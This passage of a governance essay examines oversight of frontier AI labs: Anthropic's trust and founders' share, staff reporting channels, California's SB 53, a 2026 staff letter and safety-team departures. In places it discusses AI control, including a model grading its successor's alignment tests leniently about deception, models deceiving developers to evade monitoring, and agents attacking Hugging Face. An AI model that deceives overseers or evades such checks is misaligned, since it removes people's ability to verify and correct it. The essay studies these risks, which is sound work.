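The trustees' power to request a review was more relevant in August, when senior staff disagreed about raising the misalignment rating. METR was already examining the report's section on automated research, so the trustees may have thought a further review unnecessary, but METR's review did not settle the dispute over misalignment. The trustees would also have approved the reviewers for any review they requested, whereas METR worked under an arrangement with the company.

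The trust also has softer influence. Anthropic must give it advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business, and the trustees advise the board and management. When Cuéllar joined, Anthropic said this advice covered both the benefits of advanced AI and the reduction of its risks. Good advice from people with no financial stake can matter a lot, but outsiders rarely learn what advice a company received or whether the company followed it.

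The trustees can't stop a training run or a release, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release. Anthropic states in its prospectus that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). They also can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, and would need directors willing to do it. The trustees can choose directors but can't give them orders, because directors have a legal duty to use their own judgment.

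### Who could overrule the trust

An early and persistent objection was that outsiders could not tell how firm the trust's power was. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized Anthropic for not publishing the details and said that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. It concluded that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

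The drafting lawyers had already confirmed that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees. It could also be changed if the trustees agreed with either the stockholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, the directors. Anthropic defended the supermajority route as a failsafe, arguing that people rarely get a new kind of institution right on the first attempt. It also made the required supermajority rise as the trust's powers grew, reportedly from 75 percent to 85 percent.

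Large investors would now find it much harder to use the failsafe to remove an inconvenient trust, which was the obvious worry in 2023. Amazon and Google mostly hold Class N shares, which have no vote except where the law requires one, and the Class A shares that the public can buy never carry more than 49.9 percent of the vote on general matters. The other 50.1 percent belongs to a single Class F share, which the seven founders hold through their own company. Outside investors can now assemble a supermajority of those votes only if the founders join them.

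The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared seven drafts of Anthropic's prospectus and found that the first had no founders' share and left control with the trust. Anthropic added the share, called Class F, in a later amendment and set no time limit on it. The share has no economic value, and issuing more stock can't dilute it. It lapses only after the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days.

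The case for Class F is reasonable. Without it, a public company's shareholders could elect three directors who cared mainly about the next quarter's results, and founders who started a company with a safety mission are more likely than an index fund to protect that mission. Dario Amodei cannot decide alone how to use the share, because each founder has one vote. He and his sister would need two of the other five founders to form a majority. If no majority agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes.

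But the trust exists partly to restrain the founders, who include the chief executive and the president. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders hold Class E shares, which carry no economic rights but let them vote on certain protections. If he is right, insiders can now use the failsafe more easily. Under an 85 percent rule, founders holding 50.1 percent of the vote would have needed another 34.9 points, about 70 percent of everyone else's votes, whereas now they might need to persuade only their own employees.

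That requirement is a safeguard if the founders try to abolish the trust for money and staff disagree. It would be weaker in a dispute like OpenAI's in November 2023, when nearly all employees sided with the chief executive against the board. Anthropic's staff chose to work for its founders, and many know them personally, but few have probably had much contact with the trustees.

The trust gets stronger once the founders leave. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic when enough of them have gone, since it will still elect a majority of the board and nobody will hold 50.1 percent of the other votes. The board will then divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, which will slow any hostile takeover. That may be useful protection in the 2030s or later, but decisions about how far to rely on AI for safety judgments will probably come while the founders are still there.

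### Who may sue the trustees

Because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries, its terms must specify who can sue if the trustees fail in their duties. According to Morley and colleagues, the trust agreement gives that right to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have held a minimum amount of its equity for a minimum period.

Someone needs to be able to restrain trustees who abuse their position. But the people with the right to sue have more reason to use it when the trust obstructs the company than when it lets the company do whatever it likes. A stockholder might sue over trustees who had installed directors opposed to all new models. A member of the public who thought the trustees had failed to act on a dangerous decision could not sue, according to the drafters' description of the agreement. OpenAI's foundation, by contrast, answers to two attorneys general.

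The prospectus has partly answered the complaint about secrecy by telling investors how Class T works, who the trustees are and how the founders' share limits the trust's position. Securities law gives Anthropic a strong reason to describe these accurately. But a summary leaves out much that would matter in a dispute, such as the exact wording on when the company may withhold information from the trustees, so publishing the full agreement would be more useful than another summary.

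Anthropic has also allowed for the trust to end. The company said in its filing that it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If someone not bound by the mission acquired the Class T share, directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. Those provisions set out what directors must weigh, but they would be a poor replacement for trustees who could remove a director for giving the mission too little weight.

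### Slow appointments and busy people

An earlier version of the trust, written into Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, was to elect its first director in 2023. The trust's first choice, Kreps, joined the board in 2024, and Hastings followed a year later. Critics thought the trust was barely using its one strong power. That objection has weakened, because Anthropic originally promised the trust a majority by 2027 and Narasimhan's appointment met that promise about a year early. The speed of the next appointment will be a better guide to how readily the trust uses that power, because the trust doesn't have its promised majority until someone fills the seventh seat.

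The more serious complaint is that when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, it left no public record of what the trustees advised or whether any of them objected. Outsiders therefore can't tell if the trustees were persuaded, overruled or not much involved. On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement accusing the company of quietly retreating from its commitments. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* lists the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow among the statement's supporters. The trustees could answer some of this criticism by publishing a short annual account of what they asked for and how the company responded.

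Another question is whether the trustees have the right expertise. Anthropic describes them as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The current four cover the last three fields well, but none has made a career in alignment research. Since Christiano left, the trust has mostly recruited people known for their work in government, law and economics. Mowshowitz regards the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

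Being an outsider isn't entirely a weakness. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told CTV News that Silicon Valley has echo chambers whose leaders truly believe their work benefits humanity, and that people inside them may not ask the right questions about how to measure that benefit. Outsiders are more likely to ask. Bernanke, for example, dealt with a crisis in which banks had treated many mortgage losses as largely independent and then suffered them all at once. He could ask whether twenty reassuring analyses share an assumption without knowing much machine learning, though he would need someone else to judge the answer.

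The trustees also have other work. Shah and Fontaine run organisations, and Stubbs is a professor. The trustees can ask Anthropic for resources as well as information, so they could hire technical advisers, which would probably help them more than adding a fifth distinguished trustee. Advisers who did not depend on Anthropic for their next job would be better still.

### The test decision before the trustees

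When Anthropic first described the trust, it said it did not expect trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions, and managers would present ending a three-week human re-check as one. But its main example of what the trust could do was to make sure that leaders had a reason to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed to market above everything else. The test decision is about whether to keep evaluating models that carefully.

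No routine process would bring a decision to rely on AI safety judgment to the trustees in time. They see each Risk Report only after the executives have approved it. They get advance notice of changes to the company, such as a reorganisation or a sale, but this would hardly extend to how one team checks test results. A worried researcher could write to a trustee, though many may not know this is possible.

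Once they knew, the trustees would be well placed to find out more. They can request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, and Anthropic may refuse only for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding an expense clearly disproportionate to the benefit. Neither reason applies to a question like "what share of the current model's grades has a person worked out independently?", which somebody could answer in an afternoon. The trustees could ask it every month, starting now, and a drop from 30 percent to 5 percent would alert them without a whistleblower.

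An outside review would take longer. The policy allows the trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report, but the successor model might not have a Risk Report yet. To use this power within a three-week window, the trustees would have to approve the reviewers in advance and have them ready to start.

So the trustees would probably talk to the directors, most naturally Narasimhan and Liddell, who make up the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan runs a company that can't sell a drug just because its own scientists believe in it, so he might quickly see the problem with letting a model grade the tests for its successor. If he and Liddell took the matter to Dario Amodei, Amodei might well agree to keep the re-check. He has already delayed a training run for longer than three weeks, and overruling two directors on a safety question just after a stock market listing would look bad.

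If he refused, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan could propose that the board order the re-check to continue. If the two Amodeis and Razavi voted against it, the vote would be tied and the order would fail. If one of the trust's directors sided with management instead, the trustees could remove that director, find a willing replacement, complete any required consultation and try again. The trust's directors would still have only three votes. The fourth would have to come from the seventh director, and the nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, would first have to accept the trust's candidate for that seat.

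## Staff objections: reporting channels, refusal and collective letters

Directors and trustees will often learn of a change in safety practice only if an employee tells them. In the test decision, the researchers who do the re-check would know of the proposal before anyone on the board. The researchers could ask whether it breaks a company policy, file a report, go to a public authority, refuse to take part or organise their colleagues. Company policies and the law protect some of these steps much better than others.

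### Anthropic's reporting policy

Anthropic has a separate policy for staff who think the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It published the first version in December 2025 and a revised one in March 2026, a month after releasing it to staff.

An employee who is unsure can start by asking informally about a possible violation, an option Anthropic added in the revision. This lets a researcher ask about a colleague's decision without accusing anyone.

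The next step is a report, either signed or anonymous. AIWI, a group that campaigns for better whistleblowing systems at AI companies, writes in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) that anonymous reports go through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a choice of recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. In the 2025 version, complaints about the RSO went to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The current version requires that a director receive them, which could still be her because she sits on the board.

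The company then has to investigate promptly, take proportionate steps to correct the problem if the complaint is justified, and document its findings. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, justified or not. It hears promptly only when an investigation has confirmed a violation that involves a material safety risk. If a researcher filed a report on the first day of the three-week period in the test decision, the directors might not hear of it for three months.

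Anthropic promises protection from retaliation to people who report violations and to staff who refuse to take part in them. They may still not feel safe. AIWI cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, showing that people had first reported internally in 75 percent of its successful whistleblower cases in 2021 and in 95 percent of the retaliation cases it documented. If both figures described the same group of people, retaliation would be about six times as common among those who first reported internally. The groups aren't quite the same, and an employer can hardly punish someone for a report it hasn't heard about, but the figures explain why some lawyers advise caution.

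The policy's main limit is that it covers only breaches of the RSP, so an employee who thinks a permitted handoff is unwise has no claim under it. Because managers may drop a described safeguard and report the change later, an investigator could correctly find that the test decision violated nothing and close the case. The directors would see one more unconfirmed report in a quarterly update. The policy also wouldn't protect a researcher who refused to help start the training run, because the run would break no rule.

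When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, it also reduced what staff could report. Before then, a researcher who thought the safeguards for a dangerous model were inadequate could report that training it broke a commitment. Now a researcher with the same evidence may only be able to give an opinion that the safeguards are inadequate.

An informal question may therefore be more useful than a formal report in a case like this. To answer it, somebody senior would have to find out what the managers were proposing. If that person was the RSO, they could treat the change as a development decision that needed approval. One Anthropic employee has written online that in practice they would raise a concern in a suitable Slack channel. That works for unwise decisions as well as forbidden ones, as long as colleagues feel free to reply and managers feel obliged to reply.

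### Who reads the full Risk Report

Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share its complete Risk Reports with all staff who held its regular security clearance. Version 3.4 requires it to share them with at least 200 employees, and the rest of the staff with that clearance get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explains that some information may be both important to the risk assessment and so sensitive that fewer people should have it, especially as the company grows.

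LinkedIn listed 5,567 Anthropic employees in late July, so 200 people with access to the redacted parts would be under 4 percent of them. If one employee in fifty would notice a weak argument in those parts and be willing to complain, there would be 110 such people among 5,500 readers but four among 200. Those four would also have less anonymity, since a complaint that mentioned a redacted passage could have come from only 200 people.

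The RSP doesn't say how Anthropic chooses the 200 readers, but the obvious candidates are people who already work on the sensitive research. They are the best qualified to find a mistake, but also among the most likely to share the assumptions behind it.

There is a reasonable argument for the change. If authors expect thousands of readers and fear a leak, they may leave a sensitive finding out of the report. Two hundred people who see the whole argument could be a better check than several thousand who see a vaguer one. The RSP also gives these readers a way to challenge the public version. Anthropic must get an outside review when it heavily redacts a report on a model over the automated research threshold. Employees can't order that review, but they need to persuade only one of four parties (the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the trust) that the redactions are significant.

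### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. For many employees, that equity was most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo left without signing and said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

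Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision allowing it to do so should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI this power. Vox also reported that OpenAI could exclude former employees from sales of its private shares. OpenAI could therefore leave a critic with shares that were valuable on paper but very hard to sell.

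Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the promise not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual. Altman said OpenAI had never used the provision that let it cancel equity. That may well be true, but the threat could still have kept people quiet. Outsiders cannot know what former staff would otherwise have said about the company's safety work in the years before the release.

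In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that OpenAI's contracts illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. According to the complaint, the contracts required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive their right to whistleblower payments. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing people who want to report possible violations of securities law. OpenAI said that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

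Anthropic had a milder version of the problem. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses. He said former employees were free to disclose the clauses and the company would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy now contains a similar commitment.

### The right to warn

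On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. The signatories argued that without effective government oversight, employees were "among the few people who can hold [the companies] accountable". But confidentiality agreements allowed staff to complain only to the companies that might be ignoring the problem.

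The signatories wanted companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, and a culture in which staff could criticise openly as long as they protected trade secrets. The most controversial demand was that companies not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

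They also explained that existing law was not enough, because whistleblower protection mostly covers illegal acts and many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. A researcher in the test decision would face the same difficulty, because no law requires a human to check a model's grades.

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy that October. Its framework for dangerous capabilities lets any employee use the policy to raise concerns about possible violations and about how the company is implementing the framework. This is broader than Anthropic's policy, since managers can implement a framework badly without breaking it. For example, a researcher could raise the concern that ending the re-check made the evidence for a Safeguards Report unreliable. OpenAI would still decide what to do about it. AIWI found that, as of December 2025, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had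 published no complete whistleblowing policy.

### What California law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was partly a response to these complaints. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for certain disclosures, or from using contracts to prevent those disclosures. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include injuries caused by a loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

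Such an employee can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, and does not have to complain inside the company first. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to being punished, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

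Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to each person who files a report and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly.

| Demand of June 2024 | Anthropic's RSP | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism over risks | Any non-disparagement clause must leave people free to raise safety concerns | Bars contracts that stop covered employees from making protected disclosures |
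| Anonymous reports to the board, regulators and an independent body | Anonymous reports to company leaders, with quarterly updates to the board | Anonymous internal channel at large developers, with quarterly reports to directors |
| A culture of open criticism | No specific rule | No rule |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information as a last resort | No rule | No rule, but protects disclosures to state and federal authorities |

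A researcher who re-checks alignment tests would probably count as a covered employee, but an engineer on the training team who noticed that the re-check had stopped might not. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees but requires reasonable cause to believe that someone is breaking a law. It also protects employees who refuse to take part in an illegal activity.

It is less clear whether the researcher may report reliance on AI judgment. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as the model escaping its developer's control. A researcher who had caught the current model approving a successor's dangerous answers would have a good case. It would be harder to call the danger specific and substantial if the researcher only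 thought it unwise to drop a check that had found nothing in two generations of models.

The other ground, a violation of SB 53 itself, may be easier to prove. The act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids materially misleading statements about their compliance. If the framework described human review of alignment tests and the company had quietly stopped it, a covered employee could report a violation without proving that the model was dangerous. But a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and it can describe its safeguards loosely from the start. Anthropic also wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its RSP, and thezvi describes the compliance framework, in contrast to the RSP, as the document the company treats as real. Breaking a promise in the RSP therefore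 does not automatically violate the act.

### The letter of July 2026

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outgrow people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

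The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories on the first day, when it had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. More than 1,200 people had signed by the time Fortune (2026) reported on the letter. By Andrew Trask's rough count, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers and included in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff signed, as did 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. By comparison, about 97 percent of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return.

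The signatories included Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Unusually for a staff protest, both companies endorsed the letter. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

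The letter asked only for the ability to brake, not for a pause, as The Decoder noted, and its supporters disagreed about what should come next. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. A colleague who signed said he did not favour stopping. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligent AI, thought the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but too soft. He objected especially to phrases that made AI sound like a good thing that needed some extra care. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft but thought a blunter letter would have lost too many of the people whose names mattered.

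Several things happened after the letter, though it is hard to say how much the letter caused them. In September Amodei publicly urged the industry to slow down, and that same week President Trump called the whole thing a conspiracy, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, but Mowshowitz finds that the companies have not fully kept this promise because they also want to protect their trade secrets. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October 19 roadmap included plans for a policy framework on the pace of AI development by that date. Anthropic then postponed its next pretraining run.

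### When staff restrain managers and when they protect them

The July letter put little pressure on any company's management, since it asked the government to act and the chief executive of one company had signed it. An executive who refuses to delay a model can even use the letter to say that his own researchers agree with him, because the signatories accepted that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic later decided on its own to postpone a run by at least six weeks, which suggests that companies have more room to slow down alone than the letter implied.

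But the letter can also help someone who objects to a particular decision. A researcher at Anthropic could ask why the company wants to stop checking a model's grades when its chief executive has signed a warning that people may lose the ability to understand these systems. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, signed partly because the letter helped make the possible need for coordination common knowledge. A worried employee who knows that hundreds of colleagues share the worry is more likely to speak up.

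Staff have more influence when they ask their own managers to give something up. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. About a dozen resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements was similar. It concerned a specific practice, the documents were embarrassing, and the company needed to keep and recruit researchers. In both cases, outsiders could easily understand the objection. A dispute over how many of a model's grades people should re-check would be much harder to explain to a journalist.

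Cooperation between employees of rival companies can also weaken the argument that somebody else will do it anyway. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, hundreds of employees at the two companies signed a letter about military AI while their employers were reportedly negotiating an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. The signatories accused officials of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, and said this tactic could work only if staff did not know where the others stood. Researchers at several companies could cooperate in the same way to learn whether their rivals had stopped human re-checks or whether each company's managers were only assuming it, though they would have to do so without revealing confidential information.

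Staff are more likely to protect managers when both would lose from the same decision. OpenAI's employees stood to lose a share sale in 2023, and many Anthropic employees now own shares that anyone can trade. They can still care about safety, and by Trask's count nearly a tenth of them signed the July letter. But they lost little by signing, whereas they could lose money and perhaps their colleagues' goodwill by opposing a release.

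### When there is less work to refuse

Refusing to work puts pressure on managers only if they need the work. In the test decision, managers want to cancel a re-check, so researchers can't protest by refusing to do it. They could refuse to help start the training run, but that may take only a few people, and a manager could ask someone else or an AI agent.

As AI does more of the research, this problem will spread to other decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. If half its researchers had stopped work, total workdays would have fallen by only about 12 percent, compared with 50 percent if people had done all the work. The real damage would have been larger, because people still chose the research questions and intervened in many of the agents' longer tasks. Those researchers may now have more influence than their share of the workdays, but companies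 are working hard to automate that work too.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research describes the end of this process. A company whose models met it by replacing researchers could lose its entire research staff and continue its work by spending up to five times their salaries on computing. The departing researchers might have been warning about those same models.

Employees would also find it harder to know when to object. Someone who reads only a summary of the model's grades probably won't notice that the model is lenient about deception, as a person grading a hundred answers might. Reporting could become riskier too. Anthropic plans to have AI search central logs for suspicious behaviour. Those logs could help an investigator confirm a complaint, but a researcher gathering evidence for an anonymous complaint might worry about appearing in them.

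AI systems could raise some objections themselves. In the constitution that describes how it wants Claude to behave, Anthropic writes that people seizing power illegitimately have historically needed many others to cooperate, and that replacing those others with AI could remove this check. It wants Claude to refuse to help in such cases, as a soldier or an official might. Such refusals could be valuable against an executive who tried to misuse the company's models. They are much less useful in the test decision, where the doubt is whether the model's judgment is sound, because a model that grades too leniently will probably not refuse to grade.

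Staff could keep some influence if the company made their agreement a formal requirement. For example, the RSP could require three researchers who have personally re-checked the alignment tests to sign off on a full training run, and require any refusal to be reported to the board and the trust within two days. Managers could still replace the signatories, but they would have to do it openly, and the directors would know why. Researchers would have a better chance of getting such a rule now than after the models can do their jobs.

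## What departures from safety teams show

Employees who cannot change a decision can still leave, and a public resignation usually gets far more attention than an internal report. Whether it shows that the company's checks have failed, as many readers assume, depends on what the person could see from their job and whether they tried to change anything before leaving. The first big case at OpenAI involved the team that was supposed to build an automated safety researcher.

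### The Superalignment team

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on July 5, 2023, with Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike in charge, and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher and run it on vast amounts of computing power. Before relying on it, they would search it for bad behaviour and for suspicious signals inside its network. They would also deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their tests caught them.

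In its best-known experiment, published that December, the team used a model at about the level of GPT-2 to supervise GPT-4, as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed between the levels of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which was better than its supervisor but well below its full ability.

OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over the four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the work, that the team had never received anything close to that and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI had apparently never made clear how to calculate the figure. If the company had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the narrowest reading would give the team 20 units in total, or 5 a year. If the company was using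 400 units a year by 2026, the team's share that year would be little more than 1 percent. A reader of the announcement would probably have imagined something much larger, but Fortune's sources said the team received far less than promised on any reading.

Sutskever announced on May 14, 2024, that he was leaving, and Leike resigned within hours. Three days later, Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for quite some time, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team the same week and moved its members to other research groups, saying this would integrate safety work more deeply into research. Sam Altman replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do, and did not dispute what he had said about computing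 power.

That summer, after five US senators asked about the promise, Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. This could be a bigger commitment than the original, but it is much looser. "Safety efforts" can include filters and product tests that the company would have to run anyway, and there was no longer a team whose leaders could complain if they didn't get their share.

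Leike is a strong witness on this point because he knew firsthand what his team had asked for and received. He joined Anthropic less than two weeks later, so he had some reason to make OpenAI look bad, but Fortune's other sources supported him. John Schulman, who took over the alignment work, also left for Anthropic that August. He said he wanted to do more hands-on alignment research and was not leaving for lack of support, since OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in the field. Both may be right if support improved after Leike's public complaint or if they wanted different amounts of it.

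Sutskever gave no safety reason for leaving OpenAI. He said he was confident that it would build artificial general intelligence that was safe and beneficial, and he soon founded his own company. Yet six months earlier he had written the 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying, so a departing employee's friendly farewell is weak evidence of what they think of the company.

### Later exits and closures at OpenAI

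Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, had left a month before Leike. He said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence. Nobody can check that forecast yet, but his claim about Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India proved true. That June, OpenAI responded to former staff's complaints by saying it was proud of its safety record and its scientific approach to risk.

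Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for advanced AI, left in October 2024 after six years. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would disagree. He left mainly because he wanted to publish more freely and be less biased, and because he thought he could do more from outside. OpenAI said it supported his decision, and it moved the members of his AGI Readiness team to other groups. His departure is hard to call a protest, but OpenAI did lose the team whose job was to ask whether it was ready.

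In September 2025, OpenAI also merged its Model Behavior team, about fourteen researchers working on problems such as models flattering their users, into the larger group that refines models after their main training. In February 2026 it disbanded its Mission Alignment team, a handful of people who explained the company's mission to staff and the public, and called the change routine. In July its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left, and OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, called this the latest in a long line of such exits and closures. The disputed end of the Preparedness team also came in July.

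Each of these changes has an ordinary explanation, and some may have improved the work. But a team with its own leader can object as a team and ask for resources it was promised. Once its members are spread across several groups, each reports to a manager with other priorities.

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, said he had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports that accompany major launches, which gave him a good view of the company's safety evidence. In an essay for The Atlantic, he called OpenAI's culture broken and argued that it looks for problems and fixes them as they appear, an approach that "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety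 Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report.

By early October 2026, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, and its security officers found disappearing messages on some of their phones. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". The three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

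The three fired researchers had been warning colleagues about new model designs that might speed up progress but make a system harder to understand or control. OpenAI's research leaders say they agree that models should stay monitorable and that this needs a commitment from the whole industry. Outsiders can't tell who is right about the leak, but either way the dismissals may discourage other employees, as the three researchers warned in an open letter. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Wang worried staff would be too afraid to tell outside auditors what was going on. Such fear would weaken the most promising new source of information for OpenAI's board committee.

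### Leaving Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research until February 9, 2026. He had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and, shortly before leaving, on making the company more transparent to its own staff. In his letter to colleagues, which he published as *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, not only from AI. He also wrote that he had seen how hard it is for people to let their values govern their actions, and that Anthropic constantly faced pressures to set aside what matters most. He praised the company warmly, said he had achieved what he wanted there, and hoped to study poetry.

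These reasons are mixed, and the letter names no decision in which Anthropic put something else ahead of safety. A footnote matters more for judging Anthropic's checks. In it, Sharma wrote that he had described the pressures in more detail in two internal documents, one of them on strengthening the safety mission through internal transparency and accountability, and that he would like to share them but confidentiality agreements prevent it. So a former employee may be free to criticise the company but unable to show the evidence. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could ask for both documents and for a conversation with him.

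Reporters tended to group people who had left for different reasons. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) discussed Sharma alongside the OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig, who resigned that week over the company's plan to show advertisements in ChatGPT. VKTR noted that two other Anthropic employees had recently left to "start something new". Eastern Eye's *AI safety chief Mrinank Sharma quits Anthropic to study poetry* reported that Ethan Perez, a safety leader who stayed at Anthropic, said Sharma's work had been critical to achieving a much higher level of safety.

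Jacob Coxon's resignation on September 8 had a far larger audience. He wrote on X that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". But he had never been on a safety team. He was a pretraining researcher who had spent three years at the two companies, the last four months at Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure but didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies should not make such decisions alone.

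He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that it would have to later, for example by skipping "steps in the oversight process". His account is useful evidence of what his colleagues believe and of the speed of the work, but his departure is not evidence that any particular check failed. He gave up money by leaving two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised both companies.

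Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* reported that when asked for comment, Anthropic pointed to a post by Evan Hubinger, one of its alignment leaders. Hubinger wrote that the company's own Risk Report acknowledges the concern but finds little risk from present models. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that the company had also recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". This general promise leaves management to decide when safety and speed are in tension.

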